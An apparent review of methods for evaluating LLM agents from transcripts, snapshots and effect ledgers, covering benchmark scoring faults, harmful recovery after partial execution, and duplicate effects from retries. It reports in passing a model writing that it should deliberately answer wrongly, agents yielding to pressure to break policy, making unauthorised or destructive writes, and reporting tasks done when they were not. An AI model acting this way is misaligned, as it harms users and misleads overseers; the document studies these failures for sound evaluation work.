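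In AssistantBench, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, while the agent harness's instructions were to return an answer and set a "success" field to false. Kapoor and colleagues found that models sometimes explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer. The fault lies in the conflict between the two sets of instructions. Each makes sense on its own, and changing either would remove the conflict, so assigning the fault to one side means deciding which set should change.

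A third case comes from runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several other agents. In 25 runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined, the provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator, and the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The filter stopped the run, but the harness made the stoppage look like an answer, and that part should be fixed in the harness. The dataset's existing labels attribute the failure to the orchestrator in four of these runs and to another agent in the other 21. The labels can only identify an agent, so they could not record a harness fault.

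Some failures spread across several handoffs between components. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a chain in which outdated information leads to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent carries it out faithfully, and a working check catches the error late. Recording only the origin would identify the outdated information but not explain why the error travelled so far.

### Faults in tasks and scorers

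Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation requires log analysis because people draw conclusions that pass-or-fail scores cannot support. People infer from a score that an agent is capable, from its capability that it is useful, and finally that it is safe to deploy. Kirgis and colleagues reject the objection that better benchmarks would make log analysis unnecessary, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut. They also reject the objection that only outcomes matter in practice, because a test is supposed to predict behaviour elsewhere, so evaluators need to know whether a success would survive a small change in the harness.

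The researchers demonstrate the method on the airline tasks in τ-Bench (also written TAU-bench), in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. Two model judges received each task's instructions, transcript and expected answer, but not the result, and assessed whether the agent should have passed. They then checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of 50. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the 13 models' average pass^5, the estimated probability of succeeding in all five attempts at a task, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

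This near-doubling is close to the largest increase that removing half the tasks could produce. If no agent had ever passed a flawed task five times in a row, the average would have risen to 41.6%. The flawed tasks were therefore almost impossible to pass consistently, while performance on the other 25 stayed the same. The rubric covered only failed runs, so it could not find undeserved passes.

Log analysis also revealed model behaviour that was not visible in the scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two had similar pass^5 scores.

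Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, looked for both runs wrongly scored as failures and runs wrongly scored as passes. Three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks, spending about 11 minutes on each, and disagreed with the official verdict in 92, or 18.5%. The disagreement rate ranged from 9.8% on τ²-Bench to 30.5% on LiveMCPBench, which uses a language model as its judge. Each benchmark's figure comes from a single model's runs, so the rates could differ for other models.

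In one τ²-Bench task (listed in the audit as a retail task, possibly by mistake), a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent made all five expected tool calls, left the database in the expected state and correctly answered $708. The scorer failed it because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations. In another task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. It passed because the scoring criteria called for an unchanged database and did not explicitly require the returns. A review of only the failed runs would have missed this case.

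Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup, and scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The gap between the best and worst run tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points is a better guide to the uncertainty of a single score. The agent's behaviour varied between runs, and the scorer generated new grading criteria each time, so the experiment cannot separate the scorer's inconsistency from the agent's. Scoring the same saved transcripts repeatedly would measure the scorer's inconsistency on its own.

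### When judges agree and are wrong

Kirgis and colleagues defend model judges on the grounds that spotting a specified behaviour in a transcript is easier than acting as an agent. Their results show why people still need to check the labels. Both judges flagged 29 of the 50 airline tasks as flawed, but the manual review had found no fault in six or seven of those. The manual review is uncertain too, since a separate one by Amazon researchers reached the same verdict on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

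Checks on model judges often measure only some of the judges' errors. Kapoor and colleagues examined samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs for three of their rubrics and confirmed 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many cases the judge missed, because finding missed cases in long transcripts is much harder than checking flags.

Scoring a judge by its agreement with faulty reference labels can also reward it for repeating their mistakes. A judge that blames the web-browsing agent in one of the 25 Magentic-One runs may match the dataset's label, even though the harness printed the answer.

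Judges can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested judges on runs in which researchers had inserted an error at a known step. Small models trained on one set of these runs identified the faulty step 99.7% to 100% of the time, beating the much larger GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points. Adding task-related reasoning after the error lowered the trained judges' accuracy by 31 to 99 points, while judges without this training lost at most nine. The trained judges had learned a superficial cue that happened to mark the inserted errors.

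### What a transcript cannot prove

A model's stated reasoning is useful evidence of what it was trying to do, but it may leave out the cause of its behaviour. In Ronacher's sessions, removing the model's earlier reasoning from the context halved the rate of invalid edit calls. That reasoning was apparently making format errors more likely, which a reader could not have learned from the model's sensible plan to edit a file. Stated reasoning may also leave out an intention to underperform. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should intentionally answer physics questions incorrectly. If a model did the same without writing it down, its transcript could look like ordinary incompetence.

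Statistical patterns across transcripts do not establish causes either. In a regression that controlled for benchmark, model and task, Kapoor and colleagues found that an environmental barrier was associated with roughly half the odds of success. They present this as causal inference but acknowledge that they cannot tell whether removing an observed failure would let the agent finish or just expose the next error. To find out, they would have to save the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correct the error and replay the run, which they could not afford to do at scale.

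Evaluators can at least write each diagnosis as a prediction that a later test could refute. For the snapshot run, the prediction is that the first delete call would succeed if the validator ignored unknown fields. If the evaluator makes that change and the agent still sends seven delete calls for one snapshot, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

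## Counting attempts, executed calls and effects

Before testing what caused a series of delete calls, an evaluator should find out what the calls deleted. Attempts, executed calls and effects need separate totals. The evaluator can count attempts in the model's raw output and executed calls in the harness's execution log, but has to count effects by checking the environment, whatever the agent or the harness reports.

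Counting attempts and counting effects can give very different impressions of the same models. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on tasks involving NFTs, blockchain tokens that record ownership and other rights. Gemma 4-31B made at least one refused or reverted attempt in 21.8% of episodes, against 4.7% for MiMo-V2.6 Flash, but each model broke a task's rules with a transaction that took effect in 10.4% of episodes. Counting refusals would make Gemma look far more dangerous than MiMo, although a refused attempt may be an ordinary mistake that the agent then corrects.

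### Comparing snapshots with what the task allowed

A state snapshot is a saved copy of what the environment stores, such as all the tables in a database. (This is different from the disk snapshot that the agent deleted in the earlier example.) When a step fails, the evaluator needs snapshots from before the step (A), just after it (B) and the end of the run (C). The difference between A and B shows what the step changed despite failing, and the difference between B and C shows what changed afterwards. With only A and C, the evaluator could see the total damage but not whether the agent caused it while recovering from the error.

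*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) sorts the differences between two snapshots into added, deleted and modified rows. A modified row has the same unique identifier in both snapshots but different contents. Without matching rows by identifier, one edited row would look like a deletion plus an insertion. The method then compares the differences with the changes the task requires, including the number of each. Any change the task does not explain counts as a side effect and fails the run, except changes to fields such as "last updated" times, which vary between runs.

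A test that doesn't check how many records an agent created can miss a duplicate. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes this problem in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents operate through code. One task asks the agent to request money from each coworker who has not paid for a dinner. The official tests match new requests to coworkers by recipient, so they count two requests to the same person as one. Abrich repeated the last write in correct runs of 48 tasks. In six of them, the repeat created a duplicate and the tests still passed. With an added check on the number of new records, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs.

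In 33 of the 48 tasks, however, the repeated call did not write to the database again. The same seems to happen when agents repeat calls on their own. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, 29 runs sent the same payment request twice, but only six of them left two identical new requests in the database.

Before running a test, its designer should write down what the agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It reports that 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also made an unauthorised write. Failed calls did not count. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, for which the benchmark treats any write before a clarifying question as unauthorised. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

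### Changes that snapshots miss

Snapshots show only the net change between two moments. If an agent grants someone access to a file and later revokes that access, the snapshots taken before and after may be identical, even though that person could have read the file in the meantime. Wang and colleagues created 254 test cases in which an agent approved access to a token and then revoked it. Comparing the starting and ending states missed 239 of them, while checking the whole sequence of transactions caught them all.

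In a real episode from the same benchmark, a user asked GLM-5.3 Flash to approve a payment, buy a token and send it to someone, or to do nothing if any part was impossible. The agent saw that the balance was too small but still granted the approval twice and reset it to zero twice, then reported that it had carried out none of the transaction. The final approval was zero, as it should have been, but four approval transactions had taken effect.

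An *effect ledger* can catch such changes. It is a record of committed effects that the environment keeps independently of what the agent or the harness reports. A blockchain provides one by design, and an ordinary database can keep an audit log. AppWorld uses a simpler substitute, giving each table a counter that increases whenever a write adds, updates or removes a row. The counters show that a table changed, but they don't record the values, so they can't show whether the agent wrote the right ones.

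Even a ledger may not cover everything. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent marks an invoice as paid, and an automatic database rule then inserts a notification that nobody approved. Someone who rereads only the invoice will find just the expected change. The paper's system, EffectMatch, therefore declares in advance which parts of the environment it observes. If it cannot establish that it captured every change there, it classifies the outcome as indeterminate. Evaluators need this category too, because a comparison that finds no differences can mean either that nothing changed or that the snapshots left out the table that changed.

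### When a failed step has already changed something

A tool call can take effect even when it returns an error. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, separate effects in the world from what the software running the agent observes. Whether an effect occurred is a matter of fact, even when the software cannot determine it.

Many agents write blocks of code that make several calls. If a block fails partway through, the calls before the error may already have taken effect. This is called a *partial execution*. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the oldest of five backups and note the deletion in a logbook. The agent's code deletes the backup, then stops at a typing error in the line that writes the note. The agent corrects the line and runs the whole block again, which also deletes the next-oldest backup, one the user wanted to keep. Snapshot A contains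 five backups, B contains four and C contains three.

A strict argument validator, by contrast, rejects a bad call before anything runs, so repeating the call destroys nothing.

In the backup example, the log contains only two delete calls, and both look reasonable. An evaluator also has to count the calls inside each block of code, since one block can make dozens of changes.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an experiment that froze AppWorld agents just after a database write. The experiment independently varied whether the database contained the write and whether the agent saw a message reporting success or failure. When the write was missing, a success message lowered task success by 17 points compared with a failure message.

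### How often recovery does harm

Trofimov and Novikov's November 2026 study of recorded AppWorld runs, *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured the harm agents caused when recovering from ordinary errors in code they had written. Earlier work had mostly used injected faults.

The researchers searched 13,988 runs for blocks of code that had failed after at least one write. After about 70% of these failures, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same writes again. The researchers randomly drew 200 episodes from their final list of 1,917 candidates, 100 from models released before 2025 and 100 from models released in 2025 or 2026. They re-executed the recorded code for each episode and saved snapshots A, B and C.

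Comparing A with B confirmed a partial execution in 145 episodes. In another 51, the snapshots did not show the write, although the request had reached the server in 49 of them. A snapshot failure left the remaining four undetermined.

Two language models then independently judged whether the agent had gone on to make a change the task did not allow. Neither was shown which model had produced the run. Putting the wrong product in a shopping cart did not count as harm, but buying it did. The judges agreed on 169 of the 200 episodes, a kappa of 0.63. The researchers resolved disagreements by checking the database state, and one of them reviewed every continuation labelled harmful.

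The outcome could be determined for 143 of the 145 confirmed partial executions, and 30 of those 143 led to a harmful recovery. Twenty duplicated an effect, four destroyed existing data unrelated to the task, and six made a wrong change, such as ordering a product nobody had requested. All 30 violations remained at the end of the run.

| Model | Harmful recoveries, out of confirmed episodes | Duplication | Destruction | Wrong change |
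|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 77 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| gpt-4-turbo | 8 of 24 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| gpt-4o | 6 of 22 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| llama3-70b | 3 of 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| deepseekcoder-33b | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four other models | 2 of 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 30 of 143 | 20 | 4 | 6 |

Thirty out of 143 is 21%, but the sample underrepresents the older models, which account for 1,403 of the 1,917 candidates. Each sampled episode from an older model stands for about 14 candidates, and each one from a newer model for about 5. The older models had 18 harmful recoveries in 61 episodes, and the newer ones had 12 in 82. Weighting both numbers gives the estimate for the whole list:

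(14.03 × 18 + 5.14 × 12) / (14.03 × 61 + 5.14 × 82) = 24.6%

The 95% interval runs from 15.6% to 34.4%.

The model gpt-oss-20b accounted for more than half of the confirmed episodes. Without it, 19 of 66 recoveries were harmful, so the overall finding does not depend on that model. The kinds of harm did differ, however. Duplications made up 15 of the 17 harmful recoveries for gpt-4-turbo, gpt-4o and llama3-70b together, but only 4 of the 11 for gpt-oss-20b. In three cases, gpt-oss-20b emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run. Because this model ran in only one configuration, we cannot tell from the data whether the difference comes from the model or its harness.

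The shopping app also accounts for 136 of the 145 confirmed partial executions, and only nine of the 200 sampled episodes used models from 2026. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how often today's leading agents cause such harm, especially in other software.

It also does not measure how much harm the partial executions caused, because the study did not compare these runs with similar ones in which no block had failed partway. An agent that bought the wrong product after an error might have bought it even without the error. The cause is clearer in the backup example, because the second deletion would not have happened if the first block had finished.

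### Why counting repeated calls misses most harm

An evaluator might hope to find harmful recoveries by searching for agents that do the same thing twice. Two numbers describe how well such a detector works:

precision = harmful episodes flagged / all episodes flagged

recall = harmful episodes flagged / all harmful episodes

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* tested two detectors on the 195 sampled episodes with a determinable outcome, including those without a confirmed partial execution. One flagged an episode if the first block of code after the failure called a function that creates or adds something, and an earlier call to that function had already completed. The other compared snapshots B and C to find extra copies of whatever the failed block had created.

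| Detector | Precision, all harm | Recall, duplications | Recall, all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated call | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Extra copies in the snapshots | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Of the 195 episodes, 51 were harmful. The figures imply that the repeated-call rule flagged 23 episodes, 21 of them correctly, and missed 30 harmful ones. Seven of the misses were duplications, missed because the rule checked only one block and only functions that had already completed a write. The other 23 misses were destructions and wrong changes. A better search for repeats would not find these, because the first deletion of something the user wanted to keep does not repeat an earlier call. The rule's recall fell to 0.15 among the newer models, where only a quarter of the harmful episodes were duplications.

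The high precision may not carry over to other tests. The rule wrongly flagged two of the 144 harmless episodes, or 1.4%. If only 1% of episodes were harmful and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 23%.

Evaluators can use repeated calls to choose which runs to read, but should not use them to decide whether a run was harmful. That requires comparing the environment's state with the task, even when a loop has no duplicate effects, because an agent can delete the wrong record on its first attempt and then spend the rest of the run sending calls that do nothing.

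### Phantom deletions and checks on the instrument

The snapshots in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* were faulty at first. The researchers found this by running positive controls, which check that an instrument detects a known change. The software had skipped large tables, so every comparison of shopping carts came out empty. Some intermediate snapshots were also empty, and these produced *phantom deletions*, which appear in the comparison but never happened. If snapshot B contains no rows, every row in A seems to have been deleted.

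An evaluator who compared only A with B might report that the agent had wiped the database. Snapshot C would usually reveal the mistake, because all the missing rows would reappear. Before comparing snapshots, the evaluator should check the number of rows in each table and query the database directly if a table suddenly appears empty. Another quick test is to take two snapshots with no action between them, which should be identical apart from fields such as timestamps.

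Seven episodes initially passed as harmless because snapshots B and C did not differ, but the agents had written to tables that the snapshots did not cover. The evaluator can catch such gaps by adding, editing and deleting a test record in every app the agent can use and confirming that each change appears in the snapshots. If a successful write during the real run does not appear in the snapshots, its outcome should stay undetermined until someone has checked that they covered the table.

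The 24.6% estimate excludes 48 episodes that had a determinable outcome but no trace of the earlier write. Of these, 20 still had a harmful continuation, and 15 of those 20 followed writes to file, mail and payment apps, which the snapshots covered only partly.

Replaying a recorded run can also introduce errors, because the replay may not reproduce the original. When the researchers re-executed the episodes for a later analysis, they required each replay to match the original's state after the failed block, its sequence of calls and its error. Of the 200 episodes, 179 passed, including all 30 harmful recoveries after a confirmed partial execution.

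The code that compares the snapshots with the task also needs tests. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checked benchmark tools against contracts describing what each tool should change. An early version of the checker never ran 17 of the 19 contracts for τ²-Bench, which the researchers fixed before producing their results. A rule that never runs finds no violations, so a checker should report how often it applied each rule.

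It also helps to test the scorer on examples whose correct verdict is known. The grader in *ASCEND* (2026), a study of agents for scientific computing, at first graded shell scripts more strictly than structured job descriptions, which would have produced a false forty-point improvement. After the researchers corrected it, the grader rejected all 11 bad submissions in a test and accepted 5 of the 6 good ones. They made the corrections after seeing the agents' outputs, so the grader still needs testing on new examples.

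Finally, the evaluator should check that the recorded actions belong to the agent. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined 2,334 archived records of airline tasks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The grader works out the correct final state by replaying the expected actions in the environment the agent used. The environment adds them to its list of actions, which the leaderboard stored as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the records, including 58 records in which the agent had made no tool calls.

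Some of the grader's actions are in the middle of the records, so removing actions from the end of each record would not remove them all. Liu recommends labelling every action with whoever produced it and running the grader's replay in a separate environment. If the grader has to share the agent's environment, the evaluator should take snapshot C before grading starts. Otherwise, a deletion by the grader could look like one by the agent.

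## When repeated effects are real: timeouts and tool contracts

An effect ledger can show that a customer was charged twice, but not why. The model may have carelessly repeated the charge, or it may have had no safe way to finish the job. It may also have sent the charge only once, and some layer beneath it sent it again. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to know what happened to each request and what the tool guarantees about its inputs, errors, repeated calls and ways of checking the result (the *tool contract*).

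### What a timeout leaves unknown

A timeout means only that no reply arrived before the client stopped waiting. According to a draft standard from the IETF, which develops internet standards, a client whose request timed out does not know whether the server created the resource or whether a retry is safe. The table shows five possible histories for a request whose effect is unsafe to repeat, such as a charge.

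| What happened to the request | What the agent sees | What happens if the agent sends it again |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | Timeout | The retry completes the task |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | Timeout | The retry creates a duplicate |
| It is still in flight and will run later | Timeout | The original and the retry both take effect |
| Part of it ran | Timeout | The retry repeats that part |
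| The network delivered it twice | Ordinary success | The duplicate already exists |

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that an action is fairly simple to perform at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by resending until a confirmation arrives, but harder to perform exactly once.

Some requests are *idempotent*, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* lists the command that terminates rented servers as idempotent, so an agent that sends it ten times for one server terminates only that server. The request to delete the oldest backup in the earlier example is not idempotent.

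### How often agents duplicate effects

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested whether duplicates depend mainly on the model, the harness or the tool contract. Its test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carry out ordinary office tasks, such as billing several customers and notifying the finance team.

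LIMBO injects twelve kinds of fault where requests reach a service. Eight correspond to the histories in the table, including requests that run after 90 seconds or after a random delay of up to two hours. In these eight, the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the service acted. The other four are explicit problems, such as a rate limit or a renamed field. Agents can wait, or ask a simulated operator who answers truthfully after 15 simulated minutes. LIMBO grades agents using an effect ledger, and a duplicate charge counts even if the agent later refunds it.

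The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, run in a minimal harness and three production ones (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The main results separate six frontier models from two weaker ones. (The pooled figures leave out the ninth, which completed only part of the test.)

| What happened to the request | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|
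| It ran, then timed out | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, then returned a server error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in flight (90-second delay) | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

Before resending a request, agents usually checked whether its effect existed, which works when the effect is already visible. The frontier models did not achieve the 0.5% by refusing to retry, since agents completed the task in 99% of episodes where the request had never run.

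Checking whether a request worked before retrying it fails when the request is still being processed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own and published again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first request, so the company announced its product twice.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them used tools that take up to a few minutes to show new records. They waited for the documented delay, but counted it from the timeout instead of from when the original request would run, which they didn't know. Only about 1% of the 84 agents that never resent the request failed to produce exactly one effect.

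In double delivery, the tool reports an ordinary success, so the model has no decision to make. This explains why the duplicate rate was 74% or 75% for all eight models. Rates for requests in flight varied much more, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7, because a model can respond to a timeout by resending, waiting or asking for help.

### What explained the differences

Li fitted a statistical model to the duplicates and divided the variance it explained among the factors. Li did this separately for faults that an immediate check can resolve and faults that such a check cannot.

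| Factor | Share when a check can resolve the fault | Share when it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

These shares depend on which models and tools the study included. In the experiment that compared harnesses, which used only frontier models, the model's share on resolvable faults fell to 39%. Li also separated the two kinds of fault only after preregistering the analysis. The original pooled analysis gave the contract 36% and the model 9%, which would have hidden how much the model matters when checking works.

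The harness accounted for 3% of the explained variance on resolvable faults and none on the others. Duplicate rates ranged only from 26% in the minimal harness to 30% in Codex CLI. However, Li gave all the harnesses the same instructions and restricted them to LIMBO's tools where possible, which removed some of their usual differences. Other studies find larger harness effects.

The wording of the task mattered more. Each LIMBO task ends with a sentence asking the agent to perform every action exactly once. Removing that sentence raised the duplicate rate on resolvable faults from 12% to 22%, mostly because the weaker models' rate rose from 29% to 51%. An evaluator who leaves out such a sentence is partly measuring whether the model infers the requirement.

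Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 main-experiment episodes that contained a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed no action as uncertain. A person reading those reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge. However, the 90% does not measure dishonesty, because an agent may not know about the duplicate. After a double delivery, the agent has seen only a success message, and an agent that resends a request while the original is still in flight may finish before the original runs. An evaluator could call a report dishonest only after showing that the agent had seen evidence of the duplicate or knew that the outcome was uncertain.

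### Why checking first cannot guarantee a single effect

Li proves that no amount of checking solves the problem when a request can stay in flight indefinitely. The proof compares two situations that look the same to the agent. In both, the agent sends a request that is unsafe to repeat, the tool accepts no key, and the request times out. The request is lost in one situation but runs after a delay δ in the other.

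Suppose the agent's policy always completes the task within time T of the timeout if the request is lost. The only way to complete it is to send the request again, so the agent must do this by time T. Let λ be the time a new effect takes to become visible. If the original is merely delayed, nothing the agent can read will differ between the two situations until δ + λ has passed. So whenever

δ > T + λ

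the agent has seen exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost, and it sends the request again. The original then runs as well, and there are two effects. If an agent always finishes within ten minutes, for example, any request delayed by more than ten minutes plus the visibility lag will produce a duplicate. More careful reasoning doesn't help, because the reasoning has the same evidence to work with in both cases.

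An agent that never resends a request avoids duplicates, but leaves the task undone if the request was lost. If the service guarantees that every request runs within some limit Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ, check, and then safely decide whether to resend. In LIMBO, when requests ran after exactly 90 seconds, a policy of waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. With random delays of up to two hours, even a policy that assumed a one-hour limit did so in only 84%, and episodes took about 50 simulated minutes on average.

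### What an idempotency key changes

An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the client sends with a request so that repeating the request with the same key has no further effect. The agent can then resend the request until it gets a reply. Because every copy carries the same key, the service runs at most one of them, even if the original arrives late or a copy is delivered twice. The reply confirms that one copy ran. If a request ran only partly, the service also has to resume it where it stopped.

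To test this, Li added a key parameter to every write that was unsafe to repeat and described the parameter in the tool documentation. With no other change, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For requests in flight it fell from 61% to 9%, and for double deliveries from 74% to 7%. Agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with faults without being told to.

The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times and never created a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first request had no key, and 68% of those retries duplicated the effect. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries created duplicates. A harness could prevent these errors by assigning one key to each intended action and keeping it for every retry.

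An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the service recognises it. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on 12 workflows in which a change took effect but its confirmation was lost. Under a policy that retried any failed call up to three times, 53% of trials produced a duplicate. Adding keys to every write eliminated duplicates in the three workflows whose services recognised them, but lowered the overall rate only to 45%.

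According to *Idempotent requests*, documentation from the payment company Stripe, version 1 of its API may remove idempotency keys once they are at least 24 hours old, after which a reused key starts a new request. If a retry has the same key but different parameters, Stripe returns an error. A model that rewords a charge's description between attempts could therefore get repeated errors without creating any duplicate charges. Stripe doesn't save a result when parameters fail validation, so an agent that corrects a rejected call can safely reuse the key.

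Retrying an idempotent operation isn't always safe either. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026), a later study by LIMBO's author, gives an example in which an agent sets a value to 10, gets no reply and successfully retries. The agent then sets the value to 20, but the delayed original request arrives and changes it back to 10. There is still only one record, so a search for duplicates wouldn't reveal the error. In a test with a real file tool, a delayed write emptied a file after the retry had succeeded, then filled it again, so a snapshot at the end would have looked correct.

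Evaluators therefore can't assume that a tool labeled idempotent is safe to call twice. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers apply that label, but Model Context Protocol (2026) describes every such label as a hint. Evaluators need to test what the tool does when an old request arrives late.

### Retries the model never sees

Many programs that send requests over a network retry failed ones automatically. Li added a layer beneath the model to do this, retrying timeouts, server errors and rate limits up to three times. The share of faulted episodes with exactly one of each required effect fell from 72% to 50%. Whenever the reply to an unprotected write was lost, the layer duplicated the write before the model could check anything.

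The transcripts would have looked better than before, because agents saw fewer errors and so made fewer tool calls, averaging 6.6 per episode instead of 8.7. An evaluator reading only the model's output would find one charge request and one success message, while the ledger recorded two charges. If the harness's execution log records each tool call once, it would also omit the second request. Detecting that request requires logging requests where they reach the service.

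Nottingham quotes an older version of the HTTP standard, which forbids clients from automatically retrying requests that are not idempotent unless they have some way of knowing that it is safe. Some software retries them anyway. The bug report *retrying of non-idempotent methods* (F7502, 2024) describes how resty, a library for sending web requests, automatically retried a POST request (the usual kind for creating something) and caused problems in the user's system.

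A protocol can also require a repeated call. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if the connection carrying a response breaks, the client must send the request again with a new request ID. A tool that has already acted cannot recognise the repeat from the new ID, so it needs a separate idempotency key. An evaluator who finds two calls with different request IDs should check whether the client software sent the second one before attributing it to the model.

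### Safe retries that models miss

Sometimes a safe option exists and the model doesn't take it. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) had models make a single decision after a timeout on a software task, such as creating a release. They included the original request's key in the prompt and explained that reusing it was safe. In some versions, they also included a second key that would not prevent a duplicate.

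When the prompt called this useless key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", the model reused the valid key in 39 of 40. The gap persisted across three other wordings of each kind, with the model reusing the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions for the first kind and 113 of 120 for the second. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time in the original test.

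The model had enough information to choose correctly, so the 11 wrong retries are partly its own error. But the phrase "recovery key" suggests that the key is meant for recovery, and the model made all 40 decisions correctly when no second key was shown. The errors therefore seem to come from an interaction between the model and the harness. The test used four synthetic tasks with the model's reasoning turned off, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

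Liu and colleagues also separate whether a retry was justified from whether it worked. They consider a retry justified only if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the original request ended without effect and cannot run later. They then replay each decision in three situations that fit the information the model had: the original request never ran, is still running, or ran but isn't visible yet. A retry with the wrong key works in the first situation and creates a duplicate in the other two. If they only counted duplicates in a single run, a reckless retry would score well whenever the original request happened to fail.

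*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, August 2026) tests a harness wrapper that checks whether a tool action took effect before allowing a retry, and sends an idempotency key. Across 300 runs with one Gemini Flash-Lite model, the wrapper reduced duplicates at the highest fault level from 72% to 20% on a customer-activation task and from 76% to 20% on an invoice task.

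The baseline prompt, however, told the agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. The 72% and 76% therefore reflect an agent following that instruction, and are weak evidence of what the model would do by default. In a separate comparison, a version that checked but never retried had about 20% duplicates, against 28% for the full wrapper, which suggests that most of the benefit came from checking.

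LIMBO tested a similar wrapper and found much less benefit. Exactly-once success stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and rose only from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, one of the weaker models. The frontier models already checked before retrying, and neither their checks nor the wrapper's could detect requests still in flight.

### Could the model have avoided the repeat?

For each real repeat, the evaluator should ask whether any policy could have avoided it using only what the model could see at the time, since the ledger contains facts the model did not have.

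| What the evaluator finds | Could the model have avoided the repeat? |
|---|---|
| The effect was visible when the model resent the request | Yes, by checking first |
| The tool accepted a key and its description said so | Yes, by sending a key and reusing it |
| The request was in flight, with no key and no known time limit | Only by asking someone or leaving the task unfinished |
| The model sent one request without key support, and the network delivered it twice | No, short of not sending it |
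| The model sent one request, and client software retried it | No, unless the tool accepted a key |

The third case needs the most care because the tool contract explained most of the variation in duplicates on faults that a check could not resolve, but the model is still responsible for some of them. In most LIMBO episodes, an agent with a request in flight could have avoided a duplicate by asking the operator, whose answer came 15 minutes later, long after a 90-second delay had ended. GPT-6 Astra's lower rate shows that models differ in how often they avoid these duplicates. If the evaluator provides no operator and gives credit only for finished tasks, the test rewards resending.

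LIMBO also provides a rough measure of how many failures the model could have avoided. Li gave a wrapper access to the hidden outcomes, including requests in flight, so it could block any retry that would create a duplicate. Exactly-once success reached 87%, compared with 72% for the ordinary agents. Even a perfectly informed client could not have avoided about 13 percentage points of the shortfall, mostly because of double deliveries on tools without keys. The other 15 are an optimistic estimate of what better decisions could gain, because no real model has the wrapper's information.

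Finding a safe policy can be difficult even when one exists. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list every hidden state that fits the evidence and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. Under this restriction, two local models safely completed 9 of 58 paired trials when given only the evidence, and 30 when a planner also recommended the next action. So in at least 21 trials, a safe route existed that the models had not found by themselves.

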